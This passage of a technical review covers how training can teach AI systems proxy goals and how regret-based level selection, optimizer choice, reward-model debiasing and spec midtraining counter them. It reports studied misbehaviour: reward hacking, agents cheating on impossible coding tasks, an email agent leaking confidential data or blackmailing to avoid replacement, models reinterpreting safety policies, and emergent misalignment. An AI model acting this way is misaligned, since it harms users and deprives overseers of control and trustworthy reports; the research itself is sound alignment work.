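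3. After about two such batches, draw a batch from the buffer, favouring high regret, and train the policy on it.
4. Update the regret estimates for those levels and repeat.

As the agent masters ordinary levels, its regret on them falls and they drop out of the buffer. Separating levels stay in as long as the agent pursues the proxy. But the method can't replay a level it has never drawn. If 0.001% of new levels are separating, a full run would draw only about 30 of them, assuming each batch of new levels contains 256.

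After each round of training, the second method, ACCEL, makes 12 random changes to each level it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the regret on the altered levels and keeps those with the highest regret. In the main experiments these changes never moved the cheese, so they could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. But they could turn one separating level into many similar ones, giving the agent new examples, whereas reweighting only repeats the old ones.

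In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese at a share of 1%, and some methods succeeded at lower shares, whereas standard training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret values succeeded in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Prioritized replay with estimated regret was the least robust overall. Every method trained agents for the same number of steps, but the extra runs needed for selection roughly doubled the computing time, from 40 to 80 minutes per agent in the two cheese mazes.

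ACCEL worked even with no separating levels in the training mix, as long as its edits could move the cheese anywhere. Designers can allow such edits without knowing that "go to the corner" is a proxy. They only need to let the editing program vary everything that might vary in deployment, including the objects that carry the reward. Restricting the edits reduced the benefit. In one version, each edited level kept the cheese out of the corner only with probability α. That version did worse than the one that never moved the cheese, because most of its edits turned separating levels back into ordinary ones.

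These results are again averages over seeds, and some policies still failed at certain cheese positions. Theorem 2 would rule out large failures in any run within a small ε of the minimax optimum, but the experiments don't show how close each run came.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best achievable return on each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of getting it:

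- The oracle estimator computes the best return exactly. In the cheese mazes, this only requires the shortest path to the cheese.
- The max-latest estimator uses the highest return that any run has earned on the level so far. It needs no knowledge of the task.

Both subtract the current policy's average return.

The max-latest estimate can fail on the levels that matter. If the mouse has gone to the corner every time it has played a level, its highest return and current average are both zero. The estimated regret is then zero, the same as for an impossible level, although the true regret may be close to 1. The estimate can rise above zero only after the mouse has reached the cheese at least once, perhaps by accident.

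Accidents of this kind are common enough in a maze with one piece of cheese, but Keys and Chests is harder because the agent has to collect keys and open several chests to earn a high return. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the agent is much less likely to open several chests by luck on a separating level. With the max-latest estimator, the adversary did not favour separating levels, and ACCEL ended up less robust than standard training. It also did worse than prioritized replay, probably because its edits produced more of the levels that the estimator had wrongly ranked highly.

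The oracle solved this problem by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each Keys and Chests level. That much computation is feasible on a 13 × 13 grid, but no comparable procedure can find the best answer to an open-ended request to a language model. Possible substitutes include training a second policy to estimate the best return, or using a network's predictions of future reward.

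### Selection also finds mistakes in the reward

Theorem 2 applies to the reward the designer computes, so it protects the intended goal only if that reward is correct on the levels the adversary selects. In a fixed mix of levels, a rare error has little effect. If the reward wrongly favours the proxy on one level in 100,000, an agent that pursues the intended goal loses at most 0.00001 of its average return. But the agent's measured regret on that level could be 1, and if it does well everywhere else, the adversary will select that level repeatedly.

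The policy with the lowest worst-case regret would then do whatever the reward function marks as correct, pursuing the intended goal where the reward is right and the proxy where it is wrong. In a coding environment, a regret-based search would tend to select problems with broken tests, because a genuine solution fails those tests while a known trick passes them. Before training on the selected situations, a designer could have someone check the reward in those with the highest regret. The search would then also help find grader errors, although none of these experiments tried that.

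### Learning rates and optimizers

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also change how much influence separating examples have. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained several types of network on data with a simple proxy and a more complex intended feature. Depending on the dataset, between 2.5% and 10% of the artificial training examples separated the two. Training usually continued until the network fitted every training example. Higher learning rates improved accuracy on test data where the proxy was no longer informative, and the same pattern appeared in a larger transformer trained on celebrity photographs.

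The proposed explanation again involves reweighting. A network typically learns the proxy first. With a large learning rate, its weights and outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in the proxy's answer, even on the separating examples, where that answer is wrong. The odds it gives to the proxy's answer then act as the weight w. If separating examples make up 2.5% of the data, they supply about 15% of the learning signal at odds of 7 to 1 and 91% at odds of 400 to 1. The resulting updates are large enough to disrupt the parts of the network that rely on the proxy. With a small learning rate, the network can keep those parts and memorize the separating examples.

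In support of this, the networks in which separating examples reached the largest share of the loss during training also tended to do best without the proxy. That evidence is correlational, and Barsbey and colleagues describe their account as far from complete. Training also becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high. The researchers stopped raising it once any seed diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy, so a designer who works near that limit to suppress a proxy may lose some runs.

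The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, also matters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a common alternative, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient is 1 for a weight that serves the proxy and 0.01 for a weight that serves the intended feature, SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far. A simplified Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient moves both equally. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a small two-layer network, gradient descent with very small steps ends up using only the simpler of two informative features, while sign-based updates lead to a network that uses both.

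In one experiment, handwritten zeros always had a red patch in the corner, while ones and twos always had a green patch. After the researchers swapped the colours in the test images, a network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of them correctly, and one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly. No training image separated digit from patch, so Adam can't have done better by amplifying separating examples. It must have changed which of two equally predictive features the network relied on more.

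Adam helped much less in a harder test. Each image had a digit, 0 or 1, above a car or a truck. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks still mostly followed the digit. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy on that group rose to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam. Both networks had therefore learned a good deal about the vehicles that they had not been using, and the network trained with Adam had learned more.

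Vasudeva and colleagues don't claim that Adam is always better, since a preference for simple features can help on data that resembles the training set. Many designers already use Adam or one of its variants, which are standard for language models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained their maze agents with Adam, using the same fixed learning rate for every method. Under standard training, the agents still went to the corner when separating levels were rare.

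## Removing proxies from reward-model data

No program can check whether advice is sound or a story is well told. For tasks like these, developers often train a reward model on human judgements of pairs of answers, then train a language model, the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the judgements favour a proxy, the reward model can learn to reward it, and the policy can then learn it from the reward model. The designer can intervene before training the reward model by counting and relabelling pairs and adding new ones.

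### How preference pairs become scores

Each training example has a prompt x and two answers: y⁺, which an annotator preferred, and y⁻, which the annotator rejected. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into choices, sets the probability of the annotator's choice to:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

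Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes this loss, averaged over all pairs:

Loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Anything that raises the preferred answers' scores relative to the rejected ones lowers a reward model's training loss. If the preferred answers are usually longer, the model can lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher.

Length, formatting and agreement with the user can predict which answer annotators choose, because longer answers often cover more, lists are easy to skim, and people may like answers that confirm what they already think. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training set. When only one answer in a pair used a list format, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

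Length and formatting are also easy to detect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures them by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Judging whether a response is accurate takes knowledge of the subject, so a network can probably detect these proxies more easily than quality.

Reward models can also exaggerate patterns in the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to add one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, the feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices on the same pairs.

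### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a designer has 1,000 pairs of answers, and the better answer is longer in 800 of them. The other 200 are separating examples for the proxy "choose the longer answer". If every label is correct, the intended goal matches all the labels and the proxy matches 80%, so the margin is 20 percentage points.

Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 30% of the 200 separating pairs, which makes 60 labels wrong. With α = 20% and q = 30%, the margin α(1 − 2q) falls to 8 points. The designer then adds 200 new pairs in which the shorter answer is better and someone has checked each label.

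| Data | Better answer matches label | Longer answer matches label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs, all labels correct | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| 1,000 pairs, 60 labels wrong | 94% | 86% | 8 points |
| The same, plus 200 separating pairs with checked labels | 95% | 71.7% | 23.3 points |
| The same, plus 200 separating pairs with 30% errors | 90% | 76.7% | 13.3 points |

Checking the new labels accounts for 10 of the 15 points gained.

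A positive margin doesn't stop a policy from exploiting length, because the policy can pad an answer without making it worse. What matters then is the bonus that the reward model gives for length alone. To estimate it, suppose the reward model adds b points for being the better answer and l points for being the longer one. Annotators also make mistakes on 5% of the 800 ordinary pairs, which leaves the margin unchanged. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed shares:

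b + l = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

b − l = ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85

This gives b = 1.90 and l = 1.05. The reward model ranks the better answer first even when it is shorter, but it gives the longer of two equally good answers a 74% chance of being preferred. Adding the 200 checked pairs cuts the length bonus l to 0.60.

Another remedy is to balance the data, which *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists among several earlier methods. If the designer discards 600 ordinary pairs, the better answer is longer in exactly half of those that remain. The margin rises from 8 to 20 points, but the length bonus stays at 1.05. In this model, the bonus exists because annotators make more errors when the better answer is shorter, and balancing doesn't change their error rates. Balancing may do more for a real network, which measures quality imperfectly and may use length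 as an additional cue.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind wouldn't change the error rates either. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that reliance on a proxy can persist even with unlimited data if that reliance comes from the data distribution.

### How Crome builds its pairs

To add checked separating pairs, the designer has to know what the proxy is. Crome, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tries to avoid this by starting from the attributes that make an answer good, which it calls causal attributes:

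1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, reads a question and its two answers and names the attributes that determine quality, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Crome uses five.
2. For each attribute, the language model improves the rejected answer and degrades the chosen one, changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the label favours the better version.
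3. Crome takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so Crome labels the pair a tie.
4. A reward model trained only on the original data predicts the label of every new pair. Crome keeps the pairs on which the prediction is off by more than 0.2, where the target for a tie is 0.5.
5. A new reward model trains on the original pairs and the remaining new ones. Together they are about 3.5 times as many as the original 60,000 or so.

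If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is:

Tie loss = −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The loss on a tie is lowest when Δ is zero, so a reward model is penalized for giving a bonus for a table or a friendly tone. In the example above, adding 200 ties between equally good answers of different lengths, instead of the 200 checked pairs, would cut the length bonus from 1.05 to 0.66. Ties therefore reduce the bonus almost as much as the checked pairs do, and the designer doesn't need to know which length annotators favour.

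Moya and colleagues analysed how ties affect direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If the policy's implied scores for two tied answers differ by m, the tie's effect on the policy is proportional to tanh(m/2). A gap of 2 therefore has about 15 times the effect of a gap of 0.1, and a gap of zero has none. A tie can even increase overall reliance on proxies if it reduces reliance on one while the rest of the training data increases reliance on another. Training on the ties with the largest gaps reduced reliance on proxies about as much as training on randomly chosen ties, and required fewer of them. Crome's filter similarly drops ties whose answers the first reward model already scores as nearly equal.

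A network trained with ties on unrelated questions could learn to ignore style only when both answers are off topic. Srivastava and colleagues also tried on-topic ties, in which the language model rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. Of the kinds of tie they tested, reward models trained with this one scored highest on reWordBench, which tests whether a model still ranks answers correctly after changes that should preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or extra spaces. Models trained with the unrelated-question ties scored highest on RewardBench, a general test of ranking accuracy.

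The next table gives ranking accuracy for Bradley–Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers to other questions as comparisons.

| Test | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the original data | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
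| RewardBench, hard chat questions | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| reWordBench | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |

Crome's reward model is slightly less accurate than the others on held-out pairs, where proxies still predict the labels. A designer who chose a reward model by accuracy on these pairs would have rejected Crome. Its gains elsewhere are uneven, and most of its lead over RRM on RewardBench comes from safety questions.

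### Rewrites and the model that writes them

A language model told to change one attribute of an answer usually changes others too. A more complete answer tends to be longer, and a clearer one may have more headings. Suppose the designer adds 200 correctly labelled rewrites to the 1,000 noisy pairs, and the better version is longer in 180 of them. The margin over length then rises only from 8 to 8.3 points, whereas adding the 200 checked separating pairs instead raises it to 23.3.

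Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is one reason Crome reuses its rewritten pairs as ties. The same two answers appear again under an unrelated question, so if improving clarity also lengthened one of them, the extra length should not raise its reward there. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead rewrite each answer twice, first adding the feature and then removing it, and compare the two rewrites. Both carry the marks of the language model's style, so those marks should mostly cancel out. A designer can also measure length and formatting in the new pairs and recompute the margin.

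It is harder to correct the language model's judgement of what makes an answer good. In an example in the Crome paper, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the model gives format a weight of 15% among the attributes that determine quality. That is reasonable for this request, but if the model gave format a similar weight on every question, Crome's rewrites would teach the reward model the proxy that the designer wanted to remove. Agreement with the user carries a similar risk. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial language models, acting as judges, chose the more flattering answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

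Srivastava and colleagues tested how much Crome's results depend on the language model by replacing Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model. They used a version of the reward model that compares two answers directly. Crome still beat RRM, but its lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular model, although about half or more of its lead came from using the stronger one. Both models come from Google, so the test can't rule out a bias that they share. Having people check a sample of the rewrites would be a more independent test.

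### When a proxy is partly right

Some proxies are also evidence of quality. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and an answer that agrees with a user who is right should score well. Removing all reliance on such a feature makes the reward model less accurate.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran into this when they fine-tuned reward models on counterfactual pairs. Each pair compares the answer that annotators originally chose with a version of the rejected answer that has one of the five features added. They measured how often the reward model disagreed with the majority of three human judges. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

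The original reward models favoured structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often than people, so neither preference needed reducing. The pairs made overcorrection likely because the added feature appears only in the worse answer. A reward model can learn from such pairs that lists are bad, whereas pairs labelled as ties would teach it that lists don't matter. If people value a feature somewhat, both conclusions are wrong, and the designer needs human judgements to find out how large the preference should be.

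Whether a feature such as length is a sign of quality also depends on the prompt. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models scored longer solutions to mathematics problems markedly lower, the opposite of the usual bias. A single correction for all prompts can therefore remove the average relationship between length and reward but leave the relationships within individual prompts in place. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published method that estimates the overall relationship and subtracts it. On a set of chat prompts, the average size of the correlation across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, three of them by more than their original length bias. On school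 mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers.

A correction can also fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed a signal for length from a reward model's internal representation. On a benchmark unlike the data used to find that signal, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

### Effects on the policy

The designer wants a better policy, and a reward model that ranks answers more accurately may not produce one. Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. With N = 32, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick on 44.8% of prompts and the standard reward model's pick on 21.9%, with ties on the rest.

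On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, Crome chose a harmful answer 39.4% of the time and the standard reward model did so 42.1% of the time, compared with 32.2% and 32.8% when N = 2. Crome's advantage grew when there were more answers to choose from, but both reward models also chose harmful answers more often. Searching through more answers turned up more that even Crome wrongly scored highly. Reinforcement learning can search further still, because it changes which answers the model writes.

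Few studies check what else changes when a proxy is removed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without another growing in its place. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of the five this was found when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested them. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't measure whether other proxies had grown, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the resulting policy.

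### When one correction promotes another proxy

Lamparth and colleagues produced such a substitution by penalizing length directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the reward

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

where a token is a word or part of a word and λ was 0, 4 or 8, with four seeds for each value. Raising λ from 0 to 8 shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. The confidence that the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, training left confidence and factual accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the shift.

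The researchers' explanation is that a model penalised for length drops caveats because they take up space, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Accuracy may also have fallen because a length penalty can remove useful content. Flattery did not change significantly in their data, so the new proxy isn't always the one a designer would expect.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts reliance to another proxy. This holds even if the designer knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the outcome depends on the answers that the policy later writes. In the proof, the same corrected reward model succeeds with one starting policy and fails with another. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select answers or train a policy, with at least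 two different starting models, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery along with accuracy.

Correcting the data doesn't prevent substitution either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reply as a mental health counsellor and collected 20 bad habits that its reward model encouraged, such as asking several questions at once. They then created about 15,000 new pairs to add to the original 30,000, each matching a reply that had none of these habits with a reply to the same prompt that had at least one.

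The retrained reward model was 78.6% accurate on test pairs, compared with 78.5% for the original. When the researchers trained a new policy with it, the reward kept rising, but the policy's score on an outside benchmark of counselling conversations rose and then fell. Most of the policy's bad habits were new. One possible reason is that every preferred reply in the new pairs also had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. Any proxy the researchers hadn't listed would have been common among those replies, so the new pairs would have reinforced it.

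Baldo and colleagues' alternative, Dynalize, corrects the reward during training without changing the reward model. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour, to add to a list. A second language model then checks every new reply for the habits on the list, and each one found lowers the policy's reward by 0.5 points. The table gives benchmark scores near the end of training, on a different scale for each task.

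| Task | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 56.0 | 60.8 |

The penalized policies also beat the others' best scores at any point in training, which were 3.69 and 58.9. The same language model proposed the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but Dynalize still scored higher with another judge, 4.05 against 3.59. Dynalize also improved the policy trained with the retrained reward model, so a designer can both correct the data and use the penalties.

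Dynalize can respond to a habit only after it appears, and it requires evidence from replies to at least two prompts in the same sample. A habit present in one reply in 1,000 would meet that requirement at some point in only about 2% of 200-step runs, even if the language model recognized every instance. Most habits that earn reward become more common and so easier to find. But a model can agree with a user's dangerous mistake only when a user makes one, so that habit could stay rare throughout training.

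## Choosing fine-tuning data and prior training for language models

Developers shape a language model's behaviour partly by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, which pair a prompt with the answer they want. Several goals can fit the same demonstrations equally well. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes demonstrations in which a user's request left something out and the model, Gemini 3 Flash, asked for clarification. After fine-tuning on them, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was what 1 + 1 is. The demonstrations didn't distinguish "ask when the request is unclear" from "always ask", because both goals called for the same answer in every one.

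Each demonstration was reasonable, so nobody would have noticed this by reading them one at a time. The team now has a language model list the recurring patterns in batches of conversations, merges the lists, and counts how often each pattern occurs. In one dataset, more than 20% of answers opened by validating the user's emotions. After the team removed those answers and retrained the model, the share of its answers that opened this way fell only from 26% to 20%, so the pattern presumably had other sources too.

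When fine-tuning data doesn't distinguish between two goals, what the model learned earlier determines which one it adopts. Brown and Young's maze agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second, and Yang and Park's results suggest that the pretraining seed can also matter. The toy race shows roughly how large the effect is, though it is only a loose guide to pretrained models. With equal availability and no examples that separate the goals, a tenfold head start for the intended goal's feature raises its win rate from 50% to 95%. The same head start for the proxy lowers the intended feature's win rate to 5%, and about 30% of the examples must separate the goals to bring it back to 95%.

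### Model Spec Midtraining

Midtraining is an extra stage of training on documents, usually between pretraining and fine-tuning. In a project at Anthropic, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used it to set the starting preference deliberately. A Model Spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Their method has three steps:

1. Write a spec that gives the intended principles and the reasons for them.
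2. Generate a varied collection of documents that discuss the spec, and train the model on them.
3. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations that fit the spec.

They first tried this on a deliberately ambiguous set of conversations in which an assistant states its taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Those tastes could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the tastes by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They midtrained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The first model then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

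As a control, the researchers gave midtrained models general instruction training without the cheese conversations. These models showed the spec's values less strongly in new areas, so the documents alone don't account for the result. The figures are means and standard errors over four training seeds, so they don't show whether the model from every seed adopted the value in its spec.

The cheese conversations fitted both values equally well with or without prior midtraining, so the fine-tuning data gave neither value a margin over the other. Midtraining changed only which value the model was closer to when fine-tuning began. The fine-tuning data would therefore not correct a spec that gave the wrong reason, or restore the right preference if later training weakened it.

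A second experiment tested behaviour with higher stakes. The model acted as a company's email agent, learned from the emails that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning demonstrations were much simpler, each a single question and answer without tools. The spec explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. With midtraining and fine-tuning together, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. The strongest comparison, which used no midtraining but included written reasoning in its demonstrations, had rates of 48% and 14%.

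These are again averages over four seeds, so a single seed could account for all of the remaining 5%.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach a given level of safety. But on Qwen3-32B, demonstrations with written reasoning eventually matched midtraining, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. These results, which come from one seed, suggest that a better starting preference helps most when demonstrations are scarce, though a harder test might still have shown a difference between the two methods.

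The content of the spec mattered too. When the spec was a bare list of five rules, some models reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare list, 12% when the researchers added detailed subrules, and 2% when they instead explained the values behind each rule. The two longer specs were the same length, so length doesn't explain the difference between their results.

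### OpenAI's negative results

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, had already found that documents about AI could shift a model's behaviour. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of them on text that included about 1% synthetic stories, articles and papers about AI systems choosing the safe action in a difficult situation. When test questions described such situations and offered a safe and an unsafe option, this model chose the unsafe option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. After both models had identical chat and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful and harmless behaviour, the rates were 9% and 34%. The researchers had generated the documents from the test questions, but the result also held on a second set of questions for which they had written no documents. Their error bars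 cover different wordings of the prompt, not different seeds.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers tried part of the same document collection on a larger model built like a commercial one. They did three runs, each starting from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One run added 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, one added as many about badly behaved systems, and one added none. All three models then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

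On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models came out in the expected order, but closer together than in the original study. The effect of the bad-behaviour documents on such questions tended to disappear with reasoning training. Further from the documents, the pattern broke down:

- In seven sets of chat tests, the models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same in five. The model trained on bad examples behaved better in one, and the model trained on good examples behaved better in a test of blackmail.
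- Both scored at least as well as the model with no extra documents in all seven. The researchers suggest that any discussion of alignment may make the topic more salient to a model.
- In tests where the model acts as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt it to cheat, the three averages did not differ significantly.

Each condition was run only once, so the experiment can't show how much of any difference came from the seed. This matters most for the scattered gaps between individual tests, but it also means the experiment could have missed a modest true effect.

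### What could explain the disagreement

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that a trained value weakened during later, unrelated training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 76.8% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs with a similar message. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction training, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. The document-trained model was trained on far more text about compassion (about 5.1 million tokens against 0.19 million), so its early lead isn't evidence that documents teach values better than question-and-answer pairs do.

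| Study | Documents | Training afterwards | Result, against comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AI systems acting well, 5.5 billion tokens | Chat and preference training, with safety data | 9% unsafe choices, against 34% |
| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a spec, 41 million tokens in the scaling tests | Demonstrations of the same principles | 5% and 7% harmful actions, against 48% and 14% |
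| OpenAI | AI systems acting well, 340 million tokens | Reasoning training, no safety data | No significant difference in agent tests |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | AI assistants and compassion, 5 million tokens | 5,000 unrelated examples | Compassion score of 52.2%, against 51.7% |

The most likely explanation is a difference in the training that followed the documents. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models on demonstrations of the principles the documents explained, and midtraining alone had a much smaller effect. OpenAI's runs were closer to midtraining alone than to the full method. If documents work mainly by determining how a model generalizes from ambiguous demonstrations, they should have little effect when no relevant demonstrations follow.

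Another difference is that OpenAI's documents described fictional AI systems making good or bad choices, while Li and colleagues' explained what one particular model should value and why. OpenAI's researchers suggest trying documents about a model's own spec, among other alternatives. They also wonder whether 340 million tokens was too little. That is a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues used, but about eight times the amount in Li and colleagues' scaling tests, so quantity alone doesn't explain which experiments succeeded.

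Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that training order matters, because they added documents after instruction training, whereas Tice and colleagues added them earlier. But order doesn't explain the other two results. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a co-author said that the email-agent tests also started from instruction-trained models, and midtraining helped there. OpenAI added its documents before instruction training, and the documents' effects still faded.

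The choice of tests explains part of the gap. The spec for the email-agent experiment dealt directly with self-preservation, which that experiment's test measures, while OpenAI's tests covered everything from deception to oversight. The blackmail test, which came from the same earlier work as the email-agent scenario, was one of the few OpenAI tests on which midtraining made a substantial difference. But documents about badly behaved AI systems also helped on that test, so the result is little evidence that models copy the values in the documents.

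None of these studies varied one factor at a time. A more informative experiment would put a spec and matching demonstrations through OpenAI's reasoning training. The Google DeepMind team came closest by training Gemini 3 Flash on both documents and demonstrations. Demonstrations improved behaviour on all of the team's alignment tests. Documents improved it on most of them, and often added to the effect of the demonstrations. But the team spent many weeks getting midtraining to work. Early versions of the model could list the intended traits when asked about good values but did not show them in conversation, so checking only what the model had learned about its spec would have overestimated the effect.

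### Narrow data and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning data can also favour a goal far broader than the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programs with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. The data contained only insecure code, so it fit both the goal of writing insecure code and the goal of behaving badly in general.

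*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) traces the broader goal to pretraining. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and argument can already imitate malicious characters. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens this imitation because it makes bad answers more likely, and the model takes on the characters' other behaviour too. The researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. They also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice, so a flawed reward can cause misbehaviour beyond what it directly rewards.

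To test how clean a dataset has to be, they mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code. If a fraction p of the answers is incorrect, "give good answers" agrees with 1 − p of them and "give bad answers" with p, so the margin between these two rules is 1 − 2p. At the levels where misalignment appeared, the margin was +50 points for the health data and −50 points for the code. The sign of the margin therefore didn't predict when misalignment would appear, probably because a model can also learn other rules, such as giving bad answers to only some kinds of question.

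A little correct data can reverse this misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. About 120 examples, or 2% of the original number, reduced measured misalignment to roughly 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. Data from another domain can evidently suppress the broad goal while leaving much of the narrow one in place. Wang and colleagues advise developers to check data used near the end of training most carefully.

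### Stopping before the goal broadens

Emergent misalignment doesn't happen in every model or on every seed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for each. A judge model scored their answers to unrelated prompts from 0 to 10, where 10 was fully aligned. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, scored significantly lower after insecure code than after secure code on both seeds. Three more did so on one seed. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points lower on the first seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 points lower on the second.

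The researchers then tested checkpoints saved during training to find the last one where the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than its counterpart. By that point, the model had learned 93% of the task on average. It had learned at least 90% in five of the seven affected runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. The broad misbehaviour mostly appeared after the model had nearly learned the narrow task, so the researchers attribute it to training past convergence.

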